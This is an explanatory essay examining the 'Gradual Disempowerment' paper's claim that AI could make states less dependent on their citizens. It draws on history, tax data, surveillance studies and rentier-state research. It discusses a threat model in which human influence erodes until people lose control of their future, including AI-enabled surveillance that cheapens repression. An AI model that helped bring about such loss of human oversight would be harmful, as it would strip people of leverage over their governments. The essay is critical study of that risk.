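# Gradual Disempowerment's argument that AI could make states less dependent on their citizens

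## Why does the paper think governments serve their citizens?

Gradual disempowerment is a way humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden takeover by artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments and other institutions replace people with AI in one role after another. Each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it, but human influence over society shrinks until people can no longer win it back. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea under this name in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper they released in January 2025. A version appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

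Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with people who misuse it or with AI systems that seize power. Gradual Disempowerment argues that a slow loss of human influence could be just as permanent, even without malicious actors or a sudden jump in what AI can do. It traces this loss through the economy, culture and the state. The part on the state rests on the claim that governments treat people tolerably well largely because they need them. If that claim is wrong, AI could make people less necessary without making governments any worse, so it is worth testing against history before considering the effects of AI.

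### Voting, and being needed

In AI research, "alignment" usually means the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues use the same word for institutions. A state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively". They claim that existing states deliver a fair amount of what people want, and that something keeps them doing it. In a footnote, they add that they do not think present states satisfy those wants completely or in every instance, and that they take no position on whether those states are ethical or just.

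Gradual Disempowerment gives two reasons why governments serve their citizens. The first is explicit control, in which citizens deliberately steer the state through elections, public consultation and the like. The second is implicit dependence. A state that cannot work without people's taxes, labour and compliance is under pressure to treat them well, even if nobody intends this. For example, a finance minister who wants more revenue has a reason to want healthy, skilled and employed taxpayers, whatever the minister thinks of them.

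Gradual Disempowerment is inconsistent about how much a state's dependence on its citizens keeps it serving them. Early in its discussion of states, it says the implicit pressures from this dependence "may be even more significant" than elections. A few paragraphs later, it says human involvement in the state creates "the majority of alignment". The executive summary says alignment has been stable "only because of the necessity of human participation". These claims differ greatly in strength, and the paper offers no measurement that would decide between them. It does explain that the question is hard because nobody has ever seen a state that could do without people, so there is nothing to compare present states with.

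Gradual Disempowerment says that states need people to keep the economy and the administration running, pay taxes and fight. It argues that these needs gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights, because countries competing with one another wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers. Everyday government also depends on most people being willing to go along with it most of the time.

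Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the police, intelligence services and armed forces, and those people can stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Lower-ranking officials interpret rules when they apply them to particular cases, and soldiers can refuse orders.

This claim is close to self-evident, and it would hold even if all the history below were mistaken. But it is limited, because a ruler can depend on some people without depending on all of them. A secret police force needs recruits, for example, but the ruler can pay them well out of what they extract from everyone else.

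### Armies, taxes and the bargain with subjects

*Gradual Disempowerment* bases its larger claim, that dependence made states more inclusive and responsive, on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. Tilly summarized the same causal argument in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995). After about 1750, European armies and navies grew so large that mercenaries made less and less sense. Rulers turned to their own populations for troops, and for new taxes to pay them. People resisted, in ways that ranged from foot-dragging to open rebellion, and rulers responded with a mixture of repression, persuasion and bargaining. These struggles produced citizenship, a set of enforceable rights and obligations that tie a person to a state. Nobody designed citizenship, and in an essay on war-making and state-making Tilly stresses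 that the rulers who fought, taxed and borrowed were trying to beat their competitors and did not ordinarily foresee the national states that resulted.

Revolutionary France made the exchange unusually open. The constitution of 1792 abolished the distinction between "active" citizens, who owned property and could vote, and "passive" ones, who could not vote, largely on the ground that men liable to fight for a government should help to elect it. Vagabonds, criminals and servants stayed excluded. The government's need for soldiers also gave citizens leverage, because they could refuse to serve. When the Republic called for a great levy of troops the following March, resistance broke out across the west and south. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd filled the street the day before the village was due to choose its recruits, shouting that the regime's supporters deserved to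 die for exposing citizens to the risk of death. The authorities ordered in at least two hundred National Guards. Later resistance was quieter and much larger. Tilly reports that between 1798 and 1805, the authorities in nearly every *département* of southern France recorded at least three in ten conscripts as having deserted or never turned up.

In the same essay, Tilly explains when such leverage gives people a say. He argues that binding consultation, in which a government must heed its citizens on who governs and how, depends on extensive domestic taxation, representation in decisions about taxes, and civilian control of the army. He contrasts domestic taxation with revenue that a state draws directly from exports. This contrast is also relevant to rentier states, which rely mainly on income such as oil money.

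But Tilly claimed less for this mechanism than the argument in Gradual Disempowerment requires. He notes that the dictators Mussolini, Hitler, Franco and Salazar all stressed the bonds of citizenship, and they too needed soldiers and taxpayers. Alliances between classes also mattered. Countries outside Europe could adopt Western models with support from foreign powers, without repeating the European sequence of war and struggle. Even in France, women worked and paid taxes throughout but did not vote until the 1940s. Dependence largely explains why European rulers had to deal with ordinary people at all, but it explains much less about what those people got.

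*Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientist Margaret Levi on taxes and everyday obedience. Her book *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), which covers cases from Republican Rome to the Australian income tax, starts from a theory of "predatory rule". As Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu summarize it in their 2022 review, rulers try to raise more revenue for their own ends but run into limits. One limit is that rulers cannot coerce everyone all the time. Levi calls much tax compliance quasi-voluntary, because people choose to pay but face a penalty if they don't. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, add that when people see a government as legitimate, it can expect this kind of compliance with enlistment as well as taxes.

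So even a selfish ruler has a reason to want acceptance, because a ruler whom people accept needs fewer inspectors and soldiers. However, a ruler can gain acceptance either by governing in a way people find acceptable or by teaching them to accept the government they have.

### Schools that taught obedience

The second way appears in the paper's sources. Kulveit and colleagues write that schooling for all and a broad say in politics can be seen as "necessary responses" to a state's need for its citizens. They cite two studies, but neither supports the whole claim.

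In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that many undemocratic governments, which had no voters to please, paid for mass primary schooling because they feared unrest. Reformers had long argued that schools could teach children to respect authority and be content with their lot, while other members of the elite objected that schools cost too much. Violent uprisings tended to settle the dispute in the reformers' favor. Officials from Europe and the Americas came to study the school system of Frederick II of Prussia, who wanted country children to learn enough religion and morals that they "neither steal nor murder", but not to learn so much that they ran off to the cities to become clerks.

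To test the idea, Paglayan assembled primary enrolment rates for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. Twenty-three of them had a civil war with usable figures from before and after. She compared each with countries that had not yet had such a war, and found that enrolment rose relative to those countries after the war. For the twelve wars under undemocratic governments, the gain within 20 years was 11.2 percentage points, compared with a pre-war average enrolment rate of 20 per cent. Enrolment in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the wars, and banking crises produced no similar jump, so crisis in general is an unlikely explanation. In Chile, after the civil war of 1859, the central government concentrated its school-building on the provinces that had rebelled.

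The cross-country figures are not proof. Paglayan says that some other shock may have hit the war-torn countries at the same time, and that enrolment reflects what families wanted as well as what governments supplied. According to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025), her later book broadens the case, finding that internal conflict predicted changes in schooling more consistently than industrialisation, democratisation or wars between states did.

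This partly supports the dependence argument, because these rulers could not simply crush their subjects. On Paglayan's account, internal conflict can show a government that its troops struggle to reach a rebellious region, or that its police will join the rebels they were supposed to put down. The dependence argument describes the same unreliable security apparatus, and here it pushed governments to spend heavily on the children of the poor. But they spent the money to make people easier to rule. If a government needs its people and responds by training them to obey, it comes no closer to doing what they want, unless the training changes what they want. Gradual Disempowerment defines alignment in terms of satisfying people's wants, and this definition does not easily distinguish a government that has moved closer to what its people want from one that has changed what they want.

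Paglayan explains rulers' motives but leaves open whether the training worked; schooling may have fed social mobility and unrest despite those motives. Not every country followed the pattern. Almost all white men in the United States could already vote by the 1830s, when the American movement for common schools got going, as Education Next's review of the book, *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, points out. After the Civil War, pressure from newly enfranchised Black citizens led Southern states to establish their first fledgling school systems, an example of explicit control through voting.

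The other citation is hard to explain. Babajide, Ahmad and Coleman's *Violent conflicts and state capacity* (2021) examined how armed conflict affected state capacity in 49 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2015. It found that conflict reduced capacity as measured by tax revenue and increased it as measured by military spending. The abstract also lists regulatory quality, the rule of law and government effectiveness as measures, but mentions neither schooling nor political participation. If the study bears on the argument at all, it is as a reason to be careful about applying Tilly's account of Europe elsewhere, since the rulers he described had to tax more in order to fight, while in these countries conflict went with higher military spending and lower tax revenue.

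Kulveit and colleagues go further and claim, without a citation, that even autocracies had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this was a substantial factor in the move to democracy two generations later in places such as South Korea and Taiwan. Part of this has support elsewhere, since Paglayan accepts that governments in 1950s East Asia expanded primary schooling to serve state-led industrialisation. She thinks this explanation fits Europe badly, because Prussia built its schools before it industrialised and England, which industrialised first, lagged behind in schooling. The need for workers can therefore explain the schools in East Asia, but the paper's argument depends on the separate claim that those schools helped produce democracy.

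### Fear of revolution, and strong kings

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not discuss the two other explanations of why rulers shared power that are most awkward for its argument. One comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) treats the voting reforms of the nineteenth century as a strategic move by elites to prevent revolution. If the poor threaten to revolt, the elite can offer them money, but everyone knows that the danger will pass and that the elite can then stop paying. A promise of future payments is therefore worth little. The vote is worth more because it changes who will decide about later payments, which commits the elite to redistribution. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, also by Acemoglu and Robinson, adds that the threat of revolution is most serious when the poor have least to lose by revolting, for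 example during a recession.

In this account, the poor have leverage because they can revolt, even if nobody needs them as workers or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues do mention the threat of an uprising as a check on rulers, but it matters whether rights came from that threat or from the need for workers. If they came from the threat of revolt, a state could still need its workers and yet take back their rights once it could reliably put down a crowd. Conversely, a state with little use for workers might have to respect a population that it could not suppress. The theory also implies that elections themselves constrain the elite, since the vote was worth having because it would keep binding them after the crowds had dispersed. This counts against the claim that the need for human participation alone has kept states aligned.

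The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis disputes the usual view that rulers short of resources, generally because of war, had to bargain with the groups that held those resources and conceded representation in return. She argues that medieval representative institutions failed where the centre was weak and social groups bargained hard. Her book *Kings as Judges* (2021) follows the English Parliament from the 1220s into the early 1300s. Kings and subjects bargained on the continent too, but England differed because its crown could make people of every rank attend, including the most powerful, and could deliver justice across social groups. Taxation could not have sustained an early parliament, she writes in Broadstreet's *Medieval Institutions*, because wars came too irregularly and taxes came with wars. France and Poland saw more radical demands, closer to modern democratic taste, but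 as the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *Power over the most Powerful* observes, their countrywide parliaments did not survive to shape the modern regime.

Boucoyannis and Tilly may both be right, because she is explaining the birth of parliaments and he is explaining the spread of citizenship to ordinary men some five centuries later. Her evidence shows that strengthening a ruler does not always weaken the ruled. It does not show that rulers could manage without their subjects, since a king who forces barons to turn up and serve still needs them.

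This history supports the mildest of Gradual Disempowerment's three claims. Every state so far has needed people to pay taxes, work, fight and carry out orders, and rulers have often suffered badly when people refused. The middle claim, that this need accounts for most of what governments do for people, is unproven. The need for soldiers did help to widen the vote in revolutionary France, but elsewhere fear of revolt, alliances between classes and courts strong enough to bind the powerful may also be part of the explanation. The strongest claim overstates how much dependence protects people. Slave owners depended entirely on the labour of slaves, but this did not protect the slaves, because being needed protects people only when they can refuse and when giving them what they want is easier than forcing or indoctrinating them.

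Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, described an earlier version of this worry in a February 2021 blog essay, *Is democracy a fad?*, which Kulveit and colleagues do not cite. He pointed out that democracy has become common only in recent centuries. Industrialisation may have helped it to spread, and automation could reverse the trend by making labour less valuable and giving elites less reason to accept democracy. Garfinkel's version assumes less about history than *Gradual Disempowerment* does. It requires only that industrial conditions favoured democracy, so it can hold even if historians disagree about whether they did so through tax bargains, mass armies or the fear of revolution.

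## How would AI make a state need its citizens less?

Citizens pay for the state, staff its police and armies, and write and apply its laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the influence citizens get from all three roles at once, while making the state more capable. Earlier machines mostly made taxpayers, soldiers and officials more productive, so governments still needed their cooperation, whereas AI might do their jobs.

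### Taxes

If AI systems come to do much of the work and inventing, they will also generate much of the income that a government can tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect the government to then care less about its people's skills and productivity, because these would bring in little revenue. They also expect citizens to lose one of their main reasons to get involved in politics, and point to oil-funded states as a precedent.

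A simple example, which is not from Gradual Disempowerment, shows how citizens lose leverage as their share of government revenue falls. Suppose that citizens produce a share s of revenue, and that a fraction c of them, paying average amounts, stop paying in protest. The government loses s × c of its revenue. If citizens produce 80 per cent of revenue and a quarter of them stop paying, the government loses 20 per cent, so a concession that ends the protest and costs 5 per cent is well worth making. If citizens produce only 10 per cent of revenue, the same protest costs the government 2.5 per cent, and it saves money by ignoring them. For the concession to save money, more than 6.25 per cent of citizens must join the protest in the first case, and more than half in the second.

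Rich democracies today look like the first state. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 mostly rich members. On average, they raised 25.5 per cent of their tax revenue from social security contributions in 2023, 23.7 per cent from personal income tax, 31.3 per cent from taxes on consumption and 11.9 per cent from corporate income tax, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). The first three add up to about 80 per cent, though this overstates what workers contribute, since personal income tax also falls on pensions and investments. Still, wages were the largest source of personal income tax in all 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) broke it down, and supplied at least 60 per cent of it in 24 of them.

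Individual and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of US federal revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study by Price and Suresh (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Across rich countries, tax rates on a typical single worker's wages are at their highest in almost a decade, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

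In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider machines that can do practically all valuable work. In their model, owners of capital receive a share α of output and workers receive 1 − α, so a tax on wages at rate t raises t(1 − α) of output. As AI pushes α towards one, this revenue approaches zero at any tax rate. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could then rely mainly on taxing consumption. Later, if autonomous AI systems absorb so many resources that little reaches human consumers, governments would have to tax those systems' capital directly.

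Price and Suresh simulate the transition for the US government in two scenarios, one in which AI replaces all human labour and one in which it displaces a tenth of the workforce. In each, they vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI's owners charge monopoly prices or sell it at cost. With monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI is sold at cost, competition eliminates the profits, and falling prices could reduce tax receipts further. Even if displaced workers find jobs at similar pay, the government suffers a shock comparable to a recession.

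This complicates the claim that AI would free governments from depending on their citizens. A government that loses its wage taxes and gets little in return is poorer and still has to raise money from whoever has it. It stops needing its citizens' money only once it can tax AI. So the reforms that economists recommend to keep public services running would also end the government's dependence on workers.

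That point may be a long way off. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a Yale model in which rapid growth from AI raises federal revenue by $216 billion in 2030 even as labour's share of income falls. In the most drastic of the four 30-year scenarios in Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), all the extra income goes to owners of capital, but the number of workers falls by only 6 per cent, so the government would still need most of its working taxpayers. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, rejects the premise that labour's share will fall, and warns policymakers against changing the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. Gradual Disempowerment's argument concerns a much fuller replacement of workers than any of these near-term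 budget forecasts, so the forecasts bear more on when that might happen than on whether it could.

Moving to consumption taxes would keep money coming in, but it would not necessarily preserve citizens' leverage. A government that pays someone $100 in benefits and takes back $20 in sales tax has only recovered some of its own money, and must still find the other $80 elsewhere. If people on benefits refuse to spend, the government can pay them less. Refusing to spend gives people leverage only if their money comes from another source, such as wages or their own investments.

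A government that lived on AI profits would still face pressure. It would depend on whoever earned them, and a handful of companies can threaten to leave far more easily than millions of taxpayers can organise a strike. If one company supplied 40 per cent of revenue, its departure would do twice the damage of the tax protest in the first state. Some local governments already have a little of this dependence. Fortune (2026) reports that Loudoun County in Virginia lowered the tax burden on its residents in 2025, partly because of property taxes from data centres. Virginia's lawmakers have also approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first in the US. Loudoun's residents are better off and can still vote, but their county now has more to lose if the data centres leave.

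### Police, soldiers and informers

Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that badly harms the people they come from risks losing its own forces. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both of these restraints, along with the threat of revolt, by automating surveillance and some of the fighting and by letting a government predict unrest and stop it before it spreads.

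Surveillance once took a lot of labour. In its last years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed around 90,000 people and used roughly 190,000 informants to watch a population of about 16 million, according to the economist Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*. That is about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. The regime had to pay, flatter or frighten these people to do the work, and any of them might do it badly. Page points out that AI could watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

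But the Stasi did not save the regime. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the tens of thousands of people who marched through the city, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. The Stasi could watch the marchers, but stopping them depended on armed men obeying orders. A government that used AI only for surveillance would still need the consent of its own forces. To do without that consent, it would also need machines that can arrest and fight.

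The best-known evidence on AI and unrest comes from China and predates today's AI systems. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared records of local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition technology. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, which Page cites as evidence that AI surveillance already helps to control dissent. The purchases also reduced later unrest, and the companies that won the contracts went on to develop more products for both the state and commercial customers.

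The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from the rest of the population has to keep everyone reasonably content, while one who can identify the opponents can arrest them and spend less on the others. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After acquiring them, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

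This is the evidence on security that comes closest to what *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, because people got less from their government once it had a better way of controlling them. The counties needed their workers and taxpayers no less than before, but the threat of an uprising had fallen. This supports the view that governments provide for people partly because they fear revolt. Spending on security also went up, so surveillance had not yet made the police unnecessary.

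Cheaper repression would matter even where taxes still came from citizens. In the earlier illustration, a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from citizens makes a concession costing 5 per cent of revenue to avoid losing 20 per cent in a tax strike. If AI lets it break the strike for 3 per cent, and the strikers then pay in full, it no longer has a financial reason to concede. Citizens who can no longer make repression expensive can therefore also lose their leverage as taxpayers, even though the government still depends on their taxes.

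### Laws and the people who apply them

Ordinary citizens have less to withhold from the legal system, since few of them draft laws or sit as judges, and those who do seldom strike. But the law is one of the main ways an individual can challenge the state. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could take over much of the drafting, interpreting and judging, and that the law could become too complex for people to deal with directly. Someone with a grievance against the government might then need an AI system to find out what the rules were. Most people already need a lawyer for this, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Unlike an AI system, though, a lawyer is a fellow citizen who lives under the same law.

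The United Arab Emirates has gone further in this direction than most governments, at least in its plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to use AI to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The prime minister said the system would track the daily effects of laws and regularly suggest changes, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. The following month, officials said they expected the system to cut the time it takes to make a law from months to weeks, and that human legislators would still approve and issue every regulation. They also planned to connect it to government databases so that it could monitor and enforce laws immediately, according to the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New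 Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025).

A government white paper in January 2026 added safeguards, promising human oversight and putting clear, coherent law ahead of faster law, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. It also envisaged users asking the system which laws applied to their situation. This would make the law easier to understand, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could make it harder.

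Nineteen months after the announcement, the government was still developing the system. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said in November 2026 that the aim was to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent and that she hoped to open the system to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. Experts would review the system's drafts. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that she gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence, and said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a mistaken or biased decision.

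The Emirates have no elected legislature with the power to make laws, so their citizens had little say in drafting to begin with, and they are a poor example of lost democratic influence. The plan for immediate enforcement matters more than the drafting, because an official who applies a rule can overlook a technicality or decide that the rule was never meant for a particular case. A system that checks compliance automatically against a database allows no such discretion unless its designers deliberately include it.

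### Why governments would adopt it anyway

A government could come to need its citizens less without wanting to disempower anyone. Kulveit and colleagues describe three incentives, and the first is competition between states. A country that relies on people for its defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that hands more of this work to AI. Military competition once made the rulers Tilly describes bargain with their subjects, but if machines fight better than conscripts, it gives governments a reason to spend on machines instead.

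AI could also make a state need fewer citizens for administration. AI systems can work around the clock, apply a policy consistently and eventually cost less than officials. The Emirates unveiled an AI platform called FedAI in November 2026 and promoted it as fast and efficient, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Al Bayan reports that the Emirati government also aims to shift half of its work to AI agents within two years. Voters elsewhere may well want the same thing so that they can get permits and other services faster.

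The third incentive is control, and it should worry citizens most. Human officials take bribes, build their own power bases and sometimes refuse orders for reasons of conscience. AI systems would do none of this "if successfully controlled", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. That is a demanding condition, because a ruler who cannot fully control the AI still has unreliable subordinates, and one who relies on a company to run it has given that company some of the leverage that officials used to have.

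These incentives are stronger in some parts of the state than in others. Competitive pressure to automate is plausible for weapons and intelligence, where a slower side can lose a war, but much less so for courts. A country that keeps human judges would have slower courts and spend more on salaries, but this probably wouldn't threaten its survival, and *Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate how large these disadvantages would be. Governments could therefore automate unevenly, and citizens might keep their influence over some parts of the state long after losing it over others.

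### Elections that decide little

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but lose influence. Crime and petty corruption fall, tax revenue rises and public services improve. Elections continue, and politicians still officially make the decisions. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and AI systems then carry out much of what is decided. Oversight boards still meet, but they may need more AI to understand what they are overseeing.

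Politicians have always relied on advisers who know more than they do. The Emirati cabinet launched an AI adviser in September 2026, according to Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. Elections can still matter when politicians take advice from AI, but voters lose influence if nobody they elect can tell whether the advice is good, or can get the bureaucracy to do something else. This could happen even under a government that sincerely wanted to obey its voters.

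*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a less innocent route, in which governments care less about voters because ignoring them carries less risk. People contribute little revenue and cannot protest effectively, so a government can roll back their liberties with few consequences. This route depends heavily on the security apparatus. A party that loses an election has to leave office unless people or AI systems keep it there. As long as soldiers and police can refuse to do so, voters can remove a government even if it doesn't need their money.

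In absolute disempowerment, people also lose basic freedom and security. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that pursues its own survival and power, treats people as threats or inconveniences, and governs them through rules they cannot understand. It might gradually remove humans from its decision-making because it regards them as a source of error or a security risk.

Gradual Disempowerment does not fully explain why a state that no longer needed its citizens would harm them rather than just serve them less. Not needing them is no reason to harm them, and a state has little reason to suppress people who cannot threaten it. A more plausible motive is that citizens would still use land, energy and public money that the state, or the companies it depended on, could put to other uses. They would also have little power to defend their share.

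## What do rentier states show about governments that do not depend on taxpayers?

Rentier states have long managed without most taxes because they sell oil. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses them as its only existing example of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens, although no government has yet replaced its taxpayers with AI.

### Income without taxpayers

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to states that receive large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy wrote mostly about economic development. He remarked only at the end that a government that can grow without taxing its citizens becomes independent of them, and can bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

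In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State*, the book that Gradual Disempowerment cites. Beblawi's definition of a rentier state is stricter than Mahdavy's. It requires that foreigners pay the rents, that the money goes directly to the state, and that only a few people help to produce it while most just distribute or spend it. Writers in this tradition reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

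Gradual Disempowerment takes two claims from rentier state theory. The first is that people engage less in politics when their government does not tax them. The second is that a government with wealth to hand out can keep the loyalty of people who might otherwise overthrow it, such as social elites and the military. Any ruler with money can buy loyalty, but one who raises the money through taxes can lose that money if taxpayers stop paying.

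The political scientist Michael Ross proposed three ways in which oil might keep governments authoritarian. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, calls them the rentier, repression and modernisation effects:

- **Rentier effect:** the government keeps taxes low, spends heavily on patronage and stops independent groups from forming, so fewer people demand a say.
- **Repression effect:** oil pays for larger security forces.
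- **Modernisation effect:** oil makes a country richer without the schooling and skilled jobs that elsewhere help people to organise and give them bargaining power against elites.

The rentier effect closely matches what Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen when AI profits replace wage taxes. The repression effect resembles their worry about the security apparatus, except that oil pays for more soldiers and AI could replace them. The modernisation effect loosely resembles their expectation that governments will lose interest in people's skills. AI would be a harsher test than oil in one respect, because it could take bargaining power away from workers who already have it.

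### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross ran the first cross-country statistical test of the theory. He compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy and measuring oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and each state's democracy score five years earlier. In his model, a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports came to about 45 per cent of GDP, would lose 1.5 points on the democracy scale because of its oil. Food and other farm exports had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

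Ross found weaker support for the tax explanation. When he added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17 per cent. The effect of taxes also faded when he measured it after two or three years instead of one. Adding military spending reduced the oil effect by 6 per cent. Ross acknowledges that these tests are crude, but they leave most of the oil effect unexplained by taxation, the mechanism that Gradual Disempowerment relies on most.

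Comparing different countries can also mislead. Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of these may explain why it is less democratic. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, he reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) designed the study in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* around this objection. Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their resource income rose, and found no general tendency to do so. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource wealth rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

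Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. First, Haber and Menaldo's country histories had no comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil democratised much more. Second, until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the rents from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Andersen and Ross cite one estimate that expropriations raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

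Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross also found a modest difference when they compared countries with themselves over time. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. They think nationalisation explains the change but say they cannot prove it.

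Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, found a different flaw in this research. Authoritarian governments publish fewer statistics, and most researchers drop any observation with missing data, so their samples contain too many democracies. For each of seven studies, Lall filled in the gaps several times with plausible values estimated from the available data, reran the analysis on each completed dataset, and combined the results. This undermined Ross's original finding but supported Andersen and Ross's finding that the political resource curse existed only after the nationalisations of the 1970s.

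In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016) studied 61 oil-producing countries from 1974 to 2008, excluding those that were full democracies before they developed their oil. They found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of democracy. They also found that Andersen and Ross's result for the years after 1980 did not hold up.

Much of the disagreement may come from averaging over places where oil had different effects. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide that varied with region and institutions. Blanco and colleagues summarise the overall effect as small. They report that it was somewhat more negative in the Middle East and North Africa, while in Latin America oil went with more democracy. *Revisiting the oil and democracy nexus* (Bergougui and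 Murshed, 2020) studied 95 developing countries from 1932 to 2014 and also found that the effect depended on region and on the rule of law.

In a more recent assessment, Smith and Waldner go further, arguing that any political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They regard the small states on its eastern shore as a case of survivorship bias, in which researchers see only the cases that lasted, and they find no curse after correcting for it. Ross's own results had suggested something similar, since his estimate of oil's effect fell by about 60 per cent when he accounted for the peninsula separately.

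The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that governments become less democratic when they stop needing taxes. It is more plausible that oil money has helped some existing autocracies last since about 1980, especially in the Gulf. Gradual Disempowerment presents rentier states as a settled example, but the research is much less settled.

### Do people demand more when they pay?

Experiments can test the link between taxes and political engagement without comparing whole countries. The best example comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government launched a property tax campaign there and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first. Most residents had never had to pay a formal tax. Weigel reports in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* that 11.6 per cent paid in the neighbourhoods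 the collectors visited, compared with 0.1 per cent in the others.

People in the neighbourhoods the collectors visited were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or hand in an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 per cent. They did so even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time. The effect appeared about eight months after the visits, on average, and showed no sign of fading.

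Participation was associated with being on the tax register, not with having paid. Many people at the meetings offered to pay in future if the government did more for them. One complained about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, though residents may also have concluded that a government able to collect taxes was worth lobbying. If bargaining is the explanation, people spoke up because they could withhold taxes, and AI could remove that leverage.

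In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) tested whether 1,863 citizens in Indonesia acted differently towards a government funded by taxes than one funded by windfalls such as oil money, during a public awareness campaign. They were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* A later team reproduced seven of the study's eight claims from the original data and code but could not reproduce the eighth, according to the *Keeping the Public Purse* entry in FORRT's replication database.

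Martin found in Uganda that taxation made politically active people more willing to punish corruption, and attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than failing to gain it. Unlike Weigel's explanation, this one implies that a government could keep people interested in politics with a small tax that it could easily do without. They would watch the government closely and complain, but would have little to bargain with.

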